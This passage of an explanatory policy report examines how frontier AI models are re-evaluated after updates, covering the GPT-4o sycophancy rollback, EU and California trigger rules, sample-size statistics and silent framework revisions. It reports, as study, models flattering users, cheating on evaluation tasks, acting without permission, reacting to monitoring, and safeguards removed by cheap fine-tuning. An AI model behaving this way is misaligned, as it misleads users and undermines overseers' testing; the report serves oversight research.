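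Short access periods limit which questions testers can investigate. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, explain that evaluators with more time can design tests for a particular model, fix faulty ones and run them again. Without that time, they are more likely to miss a dangerous ability. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and a second one two days later. It concluded that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop, and gave no formal assessment. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer access takes up developers' staff time and can delay a launch.

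Testers can partly make up for short access with information from the company. With ten days of access to Mythos 5.1, METR ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee, and the company's scores on 212 benchmarks. This was a sensible use of the time, but it left METR dependent on the developer's own results.

Testing can itself make the released version differ from the tested one, because if the developer repairs a weakness that testers find, somebody has to check the repair. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI had tested them, and AISI could not properly verify the final configuration before launch. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. OpenAI did point to campaigns with external testers, which found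 that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. That is some evidence, but OpenAI ran the campaigns itself. SecureBio, by contrast, was able to test the repaired variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, so developers can make time to have repairs retested.

Some tests also need a version that the developer will never sell. For expert red teaming and several automated biology tests, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot of Mythos 5.1. It calls that snapshot representative but gives no comparison that would let readers check. The card states that results come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. But its summary of the catastrophic-risk section attributes all of that section's evaluations to the final snapshot, which conflicts with the detailed account of the biology tests a few pages later.

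Outside evaluators sometimes receive a model's final checkpoint. METR (2026) received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a "railfree" variant. There was therefore no doubt about which weights METR had tested, but OpenAI could still change the prompts, tools and filters used with them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of an update that passed its tests and still went wrong is a version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI rolled out on April 24 and 25, 2025. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans, behavior that AI researchers call sycophancy.

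According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. They included better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. Training uses a weighted mix of reward signals, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main one, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Testing each change separately could not reveal this combined effect.

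*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how OpenAI chose between versions of a model. Engineers made many candidates and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, in which small groups of users tried different versions. Users preferred the answers from one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

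HH also did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, along with some high-stakes topics such as suicide. OpenAI tested for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. Its tests for severe risks, such as bioweapons, applied to potentially frontier models, so a personality update may not have undergone them. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's guidelines for the model discouraged it and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

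The tests had missed the problem, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says they were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, but in both, OpenAI had good numbers and launched the model despite its testers' doubts.

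Users complained almost immediately. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI restored a version from late March, called GG internally. It described GG's responses as more balanced, but Sam Altman had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. A rollback does not fix problems that the restored version already had. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

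The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Three of those people died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of the cases, and they do not isolate the effect of any other version.

In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The fuller account three days later promised several changes to its process:

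- Problems with honesty, reliability or personality could now block a launch, even on the strength of testers' impressions and despite good A/B results.
- Sycophancy tests would become part of the launch process.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers, who could give direct feedback.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The decision in September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra over problems with its honesty and its tendency to act without permission fits the first promise. But the commercial pressure that had favored HH continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and an internal memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end.

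### How often small updates matter

OpenAI had expected the April update to be "fairly subtle", so its own sense of the update's size was a poor guide to the effects. This one case does not show how often small updates go wrong. By May 2025, GPT-4o had received five major updates, and Altman's remark suggests that at least two of them made it too sycophantic. One model and one kind of fault are too little evidence to treat two in five as a general rate, though such a rate would be alarming. Sycophancy is also a fault that any user could see. If the April update had instead made GPT-4o slightly more useful to somebody growing a pathogen, users would have had no reason to complain, and OpenAI might never have looked for the problem.

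Measurements of the effects of prompts, harnesses and thinking time show that particular changes can matter a great deal. They do not show how often ordinary updates cause problems, because many come from experiments designed to find a model's limits or weaknesses. Estimating how often they do would require running the same safety tests before and after every update over a long period, including the updates that caused no problems.

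Even then, small effects would be hard to see because the tests are imprecise. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software tasks, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated on many tasks by exploiting faults in the test. The horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers neither figure reliable, and adds that the wording of instructions can influence how often a model cheats. A new prompt could therefore change the result even if the model's skill stayed the same.

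Multiple-choice tests are steadier, but they can also miss small changes. After Anthropic updated the software for a virology test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful. OpenAI's version of the test has 322 questions, and Astra answered about 56% correctly. If two versions of a model each answered every question once, and chance affected their scores independently, the scores would have to differ by nearly 8 percentage points before a developer could rule out chance at the usual 95% level. A smaller loss of safety could easily be mistaken for chance, and several such losses in successive updates could add up to a large one.

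## When a changed model must be evaluated again

Developers change their models too often to repeat a full evaluation each time, so they need a rule for which changes call for new tests. A re-evaluation trigger is a stated event or amount of change that obliges a developer to test a model again. The most explicit triggers now in force are in Measure 7.6 of the European Commission's Code of Practice.

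### The European rule

A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the model's risks. The Code gives five examples:

- One of the conditions that the developer listed in advance as invalidating its justification has come about.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially, or will. Affordances are the means a model has to act, such as tools and computing power. The Code mentions further post-training, new tools and more computing time per answer.
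- People use the model, or build it into other software, in materially different ways.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New evidence suggests that the original assessment was materially inaccurate, or testers have developed much better methods.

The last two can require a developer to reassess a model it has not changed. For example, after the Hugging Face breach, any signatory with a model similar to OpenAI's had a reason to reopen its own assessment.

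When a developer discovers a problem after release, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to update the report. The rule for deliberate changes is much stricter. If a change triggers an update, the developer must finish the reassessment and the new report before the change reaches the market. Otherwise, a company could pass the pre-release checks with a cautious version and then alter it. The AI Office may still have to wait up to 15 business days for the full updated report, as it may for a first report.

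The reassessment follows the same full process as the one before a launch, except that the developer need not repeat any part of the earlier assessment that is "still appropriate". This is sensible, because adding a flight-booking tool to a model should not require rerunning every chemistry test. But the developer decides which old results still apply, and updates can have effects that nobody was looking for, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

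A model needs to be evaluated again when a change undermines the justification for approving it, so the safety margin determines how much the model can change before then. If a developer approved a model after allowing for a 10% increase in its abilities, further training that stays within that increase doesn't undermine the approval. A developer that released a model with almost no margin may have to reassess it after a small update. This rewards caution at launch, provided developers can measure how much of the margin each update uses.

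Signatories must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among their most capable on the market. The report includes a changelog with the reasons for each update. The six-month update is not required if the model's abilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report, if the signatory will launch a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk.

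The exception for an imminent launch could weaken the rule considerably. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra only about a month after its predecessor, and a company working at that pace will often have a stronger model almost ready when a six-month deadline arrives. The new model gets its own report, but customers may keep using the old one, even though the AI Office has not seen its half a year of changes described together.

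### Lighter tests and similarly safe models

A full reassessment takes too long to repeat for every update, since the Code treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. Measure 1.2 therefore requires lighter tests, such as automated ones, throughout a model's life. The developer chooses the trigger points for these tests and must justify them in its framework. The trigger points can depend on time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, compute used per answer, or affordances. The tests do not have to meet the Code's standards for rigor or involve outside evaluators. If the results are worrying, the developer must investigate further, with a full reassessment if necessary.

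METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template based mainly on the Code's third draft, describes three possible triggers for testing. A company could test at each doubling of effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It could test at particular stages, such as before and after each round of fine-tuning, or before giving the model network access. Or it could test more thoroughly whenever a score passes a preset level. METR suggests choosing one or two of these, and recommends testing at each doubling of compute and before a model starts running significant internal operations. Neither would trigger a test for most updates after launch. The template has a separate list for those, which includes new patterns of use and changes to the software around the model.

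The Code also offers a shortcut for models that resemble one already assessed. For a particular risk, a developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must either have completed the full assessment, with its Model Report delivered, or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The developer must know the reference model well, which the Code assumes for its own models, and must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

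- The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm.
- Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, affordances or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk materially.

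A model that qualifies needs no outside evaluation for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates.

Whether a model meets the benchmark condition depends mostly on the margin allowed for measurement error. If a developer runs ten independent benchmarks on a model exactly as capable as the reference model, chance alone will put about half of the scores slightly above the reference model's. Without a margin, the model would pass only if all ten scores were equal or lower, which would happen about once in a thousand attempts (0.5¹⁰). The Code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error but does not specify its size.

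Another danger is that a developer compares each version only with the one before it, so small increases add up. The Code seems to prevent this, because a recent reference model must itself have completed the full assessment. A model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference without it, but this exception matters less each month, since few new frontier models will score as low as one that old. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped, which is a long time to leave a model on sale after the argument for its safety has failed.

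### What counts as a substantial modification

In California, the main trigger is deploying a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, which requires a new transparency report. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not define this term and leaves large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Smaller frontier developers have no framework, so they can decide case by case without disclosing their criteria.

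The National Law Review's guide to the law repeats the phrase "substantially modified" without giving a test for it. According to the guide, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, but these definitions determine who the law covers. The legislature, or a court ruling on a dispute, would probably have to define "substantially modified". Anthropic used the same words when it proposed that developers update their system cards "if models are substantially modified".

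Another California law requires developers to publish information about the training data for new and substantially modified generative AI systems. It defines a substantial modification as a new version or other update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. Courts would not have to apply that definition to SB 53, but lawyers would surely cite it. It would cover most of the updates that companies advertise as improvements.

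Even a clear definition would not guarantee new tests, because the report only has to summarize assessments the developer carried out under its own framework. If the framework did not require a new assessment of the modified model, the developer could presumably report that and still comply with this part of the law.

SB 53 also contains a trigger based on training compute, though it applies only once to each model. The compute total that makes a model a frontier model includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is below the threshold, but another 2 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning would take it over, to 1.1 × 10²⁶. The developer would then have to publish a report when it deployed the updated model.

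Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company cannot find out the original figure for a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁵, more than three times the amount that puts a new model in the systemic-risk class.

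This threshold is easy to apply, and it spares the many small firms that adapt models for ordinary purposes. But it measures the compute used for a modification, and removing a model's safeguards takes little. Fine-tuning on 340 examples stripped GPT-4's refusal training and used far less than a third of the model's original training compute. The threshold also does not apply to the original developer. The Commission treats that company's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle, so its updates fall under Measure 7.6.

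### What the companies have committed to

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework follows Measure 7.6 closely, but in softer language.

| | EU Code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the model that can require an update | Material changes in abilities, tendencies or affordances | Material changes in abilities |
| Deliberate changes | Reassessment finished before the change reaches the market | Reassessment finished before the report is updated |
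| Every six months | Send an updated report | Decide whether to update the report |
| Exception for an unchanged model | Abilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed | Abilities have not "materially" changed |
| Lighter tests | Required throughout the model's life | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them |

Both documents also cover serious incidents and changes in how people use the model. The main difference is that OpenAI's framework leaves out tendencies, such as how honest a model is or how willing it is to act without permission. GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor on both. If an update to a released model introduced such faults, the examples in OpenAI's framework would not clearly call for a new report. The Code would still apply, and the fuller framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may be stricter, but California can hold the company only to the published version.

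The published version also never explains how OpenAI decides that a model is "substantially modified", although California's SB 53 requires that explanation. Its section on updates covers models "subject to the EU AI Act". OpenAI could answer that it treats Model Reports and California's transparency reports as the same document, and that it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model to see whether a new report is due, but a reader still cannot tell how large a change has to be.

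OpenAI's triggers for re-evaluation may soon change. OpenAI (2026) calls the older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, and Constantin reported that by August the company was rewriting the framework.

Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has already publicly analyzed. For a model used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

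A change that makes a model less safe without making it more capable does not trigger the separate analysis. If Anthropic weakened a filter described in its last Risk Report, it would have to track the change and, if it was noteworthy, report it. It would generally do so in the next Risk Report, which could be months later. The policy does commit the company to "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes of this kind do not significantly increase risk.

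Anthropic's earlier triggers were numerical. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. In October 2024, the company extended the interval to six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements because, it said, the three-month schedule had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. The policy at that time also required a follow-up assessment before the company could deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold, to confirm that the model did not need even stronger safeguards.

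Other developers also started with numerical thresholds for repeating tests. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, instead calls for another assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

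All three companies now rely mostly on words such as "material" and "significantly" to define when a changed model must be evaluated again. Dropping the numerical thresholds was reasonable because the amount of training is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do once developers add tools and more computing time per answer. But an auditor with access to the training records could have checked whether a company had missed a fourfold increase. It is much harder to show that a company should have found a model "significantly more capable" and did not.

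### What each kind of trigger misses

| Trigger | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of computing | Each doubling of effective compute | Cheap fine-tuning, new tools, prompts and filters |
| Elapsed time | A report every six months | Harm done between two dates |
| Measured capability | A score that passes a danger threshold | Worse behavior or weaker safeguards at the same level of ability |
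| Type of change | Any further post-training, or any new tool | New jailbreaks and new uses of an unchanged model |

When an increase in compute triggers re-evaluation, the number of tests depends heavily on how large the increase must be. A developer that increases effective compute tenfold will pass three doublings but only one quadrupling, so Anthropic's old rule, which required tests at each quadrupling, would have required a third as many as METR's template, which requires them at each doubling.

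Time-based triggers catch changes that other triggers miss, including a series of updates that each seemed too small to matter. They also create work when nothing has changed, which can leave safety engineers writing redundant documents.

Capability triggers come closest to measuring danger directly. OpenAI used one for Astra. After an early assessment found that the model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, the company ran further evaluations before classifying it as Critical. But a developer has to test a model to learn its capability, so it cannot use a capability trigger to decide when to start testing.

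Developers can apply a trigger based on the type of change before running any test, because their engineers already know what they changed. An outsider with access to the change records can also check whether the developer followed the rule. This trigger therefore works well with one based on test results. The type of change determines whether to run a light test, and the result determines how much more testing to do. Re-evaluating on a fixed schedule can then catch gradual drift.

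Charnock and colleagues propose a similar scale for outside evaluators. For a minor update, evaluators might only need to send the model questions and read the answers. A significant jump in capability would call for some access to the model's internals and substantial information about it. For a step change, or when the release decision depends on the result, they might need full access to the internals, including the ability to fine-tune the model. But someone must judge the size of an update before the evaluators arrive. That judgment should rest on at least a light test, because developers can get it wrong, as OpenAI did when it expected its sycophantic update to be subtle.

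### How many trials a comparison needs

Most of these rules depend on whether a model has changed "materially", and developers usually decide this by comparing test results. Small tests are poor at it. Suppose that 10% of attempts to get dangerous help from the old version succeed, and the developer wants to notice if the rate for the new version is 15%. A standard approximation for the number of attempts needed on each version is

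n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 680 attempts per version. Smaller differences take many more, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. To detect a rise from 10% to 12.5%, the developer would need about 2,500 attempts per version.

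The developer needs fewer tasks if both versions attempt the same ones, since a hard task tends to be hard for both. If the two versions' results correlate at 0.5 across tasks, about 350 tasks are enough to detect the rise from 10% to 15%.

Very rare failures need a different calculation. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is

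p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

After 300 attempts with no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be almost 1%. If attackers made 10,000 attempts, about 100 could succeed. To lower that upper limit to 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a dangerous answer.

These figures assume that the attempts are independent. Running ten prompts 30 times each also gives 300 attempts, but a model that refuses a prompt once will probably refuse it again. If repeated answers to one prompt have a correlation of 0.2, the 300 attempts are equivalent to only about 44 independent ones, and the limit rises to nearly 7%.

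The most common mistake is to treat "no significant difference" as proof that two versions are equally safe. Suppose a developer makes 100 attempts on each version, and 10 succeed on the old one and 15 on the new one. The difference is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the change is

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n]

which runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 14. The data are consistent with a slightly safer model, and also with one whose failure rate has more than doubled. In a test this small, the developer would miss a real increase from 10% to 15% about four times out of five. A company that treats the lack of a significant difference as a pass can therefore improve its chances by testing less.

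Medical researchers avoid this problem with a non-inferiority test. The developer first states the largest increase it would tolerate, d, and the new version passes only if the whole confidence interval lies below d. If the two versions have the same true rate p, the number of attempts needed on each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

With a rate of 10%, this comes to about 570 attempts per version for a tolerance of 5 percentage points, and about 3,500 for a tolerance of 2 points. A smaller test has a wider interval and is harder to pass, so the developer has a reason to test more. The Code does not require this method, though it lists sample size and statistical power among the signs of a sound evaluation. It is hard to see what other method would be adequate for the "similarly safe or safer" route, where the developer's whole argument is that a new model is no worse.

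A developer that runs many comparisons will also get false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, an unchanged model has a 64% chance of showing at least one significant difference (1 − 0.95²⁰). The developer should repeat any test that shows a difference, using new questions and a number of repeats fixed in advance. Otherwise it could keep testing until it got the result it wanted.

### Approving changes in advance

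Medical device regulators can allow frequent updates without reviewing each one. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That rule suits hardware better than software that its maker retrains every few months. In December 2022, Congress explicitly authorized the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

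In a plan under the FDA's final December 2024 guidance for AI software, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, a company whose software finds tumors in scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan would specify where the images come from, how the company will keep test images out of the training data, and the minimum accuracy the new version must reach. If a version falls short, the company cannot release it under the plan. The company also needs a new review for any change outside the plan, such as a new kind of diagnosis.

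The AI Office could accept similar plans for frontier models. Developers already have to describe in their Model Reports how they intend to develop the model over the next six months and what would invalidate the case for its safety. A plan would add the tests for each type of update and the results that would stop the update. The developer would have to set these limits before seeing the scores, when it had less reason to be lenient, and an auditor could later check each update against the plan.

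The comparison has limits. The tumor software has one job, and its maker can measure its performance. But a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and an update can change behavior the plan doesn't cover. The FDA also approves the plan before the device goes on sale, while the AI Office receives Model Reports without approving them. Plans would therefore suit narrow, frequent changes, such as filter updates and new system prompts, better than further training.

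### Four updates, as an illustration

This example continues with the imaginary company from the earlier safety margin example, after it improved its filters. The new numbers are also invented. The company's model completes 30% of the dangerous tasks with its safeguards off, and 3% of attempts get past the safeguards. Multiplying these rates by the margin of 1.98 gives just under 18 successes per 1,000 attempts, against a limit of 20. The company now wants to make four updates.

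| Update | Results it can keep | New tests before launch | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt for shorter, friendlier answers | Abilities with safeguards off | Light tests of refusals and monitoring | Launch if there is no sign of a decline |
| New tool: a command line | Biology and chemistry, if the tool adds nothing there | Full reassessment of hacking and loss of control | Hold: 21 per 1,000 |
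| Further post-training | Almost none | Full reassessment | Depends on the results |
| Weaker filter, to block fewer harmless requests | Abilities with safeguards off | Large automated attack on the filter | Reject: 24 per 1,000 |

The system prompt is the easiest case because a change of tone is unlikely to add a dangerous ability. The company still runs the light tests because a friendlier model may refuse less. If the prompt also mentioned that a monitor reads the model's reasoning, the company would have to repeat its monitoring tests in full, given how GPT-6 Astra reacted to such a message.

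The command line is a new affordance, which the Code lists as a possible reason to reassess the model. The company finds that the model now completes 36% of the dangerous tasks. The adjusted rate is 0.36 × 0.03 × 1.98, or about 21 per 1,000, so the company must hold the tool back. It could offer the tool only to customers it has checked, or improve the filter until no more than 2.8% of attempts get through.

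Further post-training changes the weights, so it can affect any result. If the filter still works as well as before, the model's completion rate on the dangerous tasks can rise by 3.7 percentage points, to about 33.7%, before the adjusted rate passes 20 per 1,000. Even if the training has not changed the completion rate, the company would need about 2,400 attempts on each version for an 80% chance of showing that any increase is smaller than 3.7 points. The company could reasonably combine several rounds of training into one release and test them together.

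The weaker filter raises the share of attempts that get through from 3% to 4%, and the adjusted rate to about 24 per 1,000. It may still look like the smallest of the four changes, because the model itself stays the same and customers will probably welcome it. A quick check would probably have missed the increase, since the company would need roughly 5,300 attempts on each filter for an 80% chance of detecting it. Under the Code, the company could not launch this change, because its case for accepting the risk depends on the filter. In California, it might not have to publish a new report, because it could argue that the filter is not part of the model and that changing it therefore does not modify the model.

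## When the developer rewrites its own framework

A re-evaluation trigger offers no protection once the developer removes it from its framework. California can seek up to $1 million each time a large developer fails to follow its own framework, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). But California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains the main duties of SB 53, does not stop the developer from lowering the standards in that framework.

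Suppose a company has promised to withhold any model that scores above 50% on a hacking test, and its new model scores 55%. Releasing the model would break the promise, and therefore the law. The company could instead raise the limit to 60%, publish the revised framework with a reason for the change, and release the model lawfully. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they update their frameworks, so a company could promise there never to relax a limit during an evaluation, but it could later delete that promise too.

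### How to measure a silent change

The Midas Project, a nonprofit, logs edits that AI companies make to their policies without announcing them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, was the first to systematically measure how much a reader would miss. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve companies' frameworks, compared twelve pairs of successive versions, and traced 710 commitments through them. A commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, however weakly, from "must" down to "may".

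A change to a commitment is "material" if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a sentence without changing its strength is not.

Zhu then looked at the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. A change is announced if somebody who read only that account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account identifies the commitment or its general area but leaves out the direction or substance. It is silent if the account does not point even to the area. The silent revision rate has two forms:

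strict rate = (S + P) ÷ M

lenient rate = S ÷ M

where M is the number of material changes, S the number of silent ones and P the number of partially announced ones. Google DeepMind's version 3.1, for example, made 27 material changes, of which 3 were silent and 10 partially announced. Its strict rate is 13 ÷ 27, or 48%, and its lenient rate is 3 ÷ 27, or 11%.

### What the study found

Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of the changes. Zhu found none for the other four, all by xAI. The eight contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent. Another 134, about a third, were partially announced, meaning a reader would learn roughly where to look but not what had changed. The lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is therefore 30%, and the strict rate, which also counts the partially announced ones, is 64%.

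| Revision | Words in the developer's account | Material changes | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 4,710 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 14,274 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 1,971 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 863 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 358 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 1,353 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
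| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 291 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 2,139 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Longer explanations did not make the changes much clearer. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its framework but left a larger share of the changes unclear than Google DeepMind did in 358 words. Explanations with more separate items tended to leave a smaller share unclear, but eight revisions are too few to be confident about that.

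Across all twelve pairs, developers materially changed 306 existing commitments. In 230 cases (75%), they weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. This figure excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of them from Meta, so it does not show that the frameworks became weaker overall by anything close to 75%. If the new commitments are counted as changes, that share falls to just under half.

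On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers were therefore about as likely to omit a strengthening altogether as a weakening, but when they weakened something, they more often mentioned the area without giving the direction. The usual significance test gives p = 0.02 for the difference on the strict reading, but this overstates the evidence because the test treats changes within one revision as independent. Seven of the eight revisions showed the same pattern, though several contained only two to four strengthenings.

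When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised "stronger requirements" for reducing risk. Zhu's line-by-line comparison found 42 material changes, of which ten were additions and 32 altered existing commitments. Zhu classed 30 of those 32 as weakenings. Both descriptions can be true, since a company can tighten one important rule while loosening many smaller ones. A forum post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warned at the time that the changelog was incomplete, and Zhu later found that the changelog gave no hint of ten of the 42 changes.

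### How far to trust the numbers

Anthropic's Claude, an AI model, did the first round of coding. Zhu then checked many of the results individually, and Claude models repeated all or part of the work several times to test reliability. No other person coded independently. The repeats show that different Claude models apply the rules in much the same way, but not that a lawyer or a regulator would apply them that way too. Also, 165 of the 392 changes came from Anthropic's own policy, so coding by a person or another company's model would be a useful check. Zhu has released the materials for such a check.

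Two further Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments and agreed closely with Zhu's codes on whether a change was material, scoring 0.94 and 1.00 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They scored only about 0.6 on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

This uncertainty affects the lenient rate much more than the strict one. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. It seems fairly safe to conclude that developers do not clearly announce most material changes. The share they don't mention at all depends on how specific a changelog entry must be to count as a mention. If each section of a framework counts only once, the strict rate drops to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

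Some of the study's individual judgments are also open to dispute. Its examples of silent weakening include Anthropic's first revision, in which a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" replaced a general commitment to pause when safety measures fell behind. But version 2.2 of the policy still contained a narrower commitment to pause training. Anthropic removed it in version 3.0 and explained the decision at length.

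Zhu has no comparable figures for other regulated documents, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high. A change missing from the changelog also doesn't show that the developer meant to hide it. The people who write a changelog may describe only the changes they set out to make and overlook the rest.

### What the laws require

| | SB 53 (California) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Changes covered | "Material modification", which the law does not define | Any update |
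| What the developer must produce | The modified framework and a justification | A changelog describing how and why the framework changed, with a version number and date |
| Who receives it | The public | The AI Office, without redactions |
| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days after the developer confirms the update |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Every 12 months, or sooner if something has materially undermined the framework |

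New York and Illinois have adopted California's 30-day rule (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*; Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The European Commission's Code also requires signatories to record, at each review, any time they failed to follow their framework and why. That record would help the AI Office notice if a company had broken a rule and then rewritten it.

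Both deadlines start when the developer changes its framework, so it can begin using a weaker rule before anyone outside the company knows about it. In California, this gap can last a month. SB 53 does not settle which version binds the company in the meantime, although a court might well hold it to the published one.

OpenAI's governance framework goes slightly further than California requires, since the company promises to publish the changes as well as the justifications. Its legal department oversees the process, and material updates go to the board's safety committee "for oversight", though the framework does not give the committee a vote on them.

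The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions Zhu examined from before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five from afterwards. With so few revisions, this difference is not evidence that the law made things worse, but there is no sign of improvement either.

### Giving a reason and listing the changes

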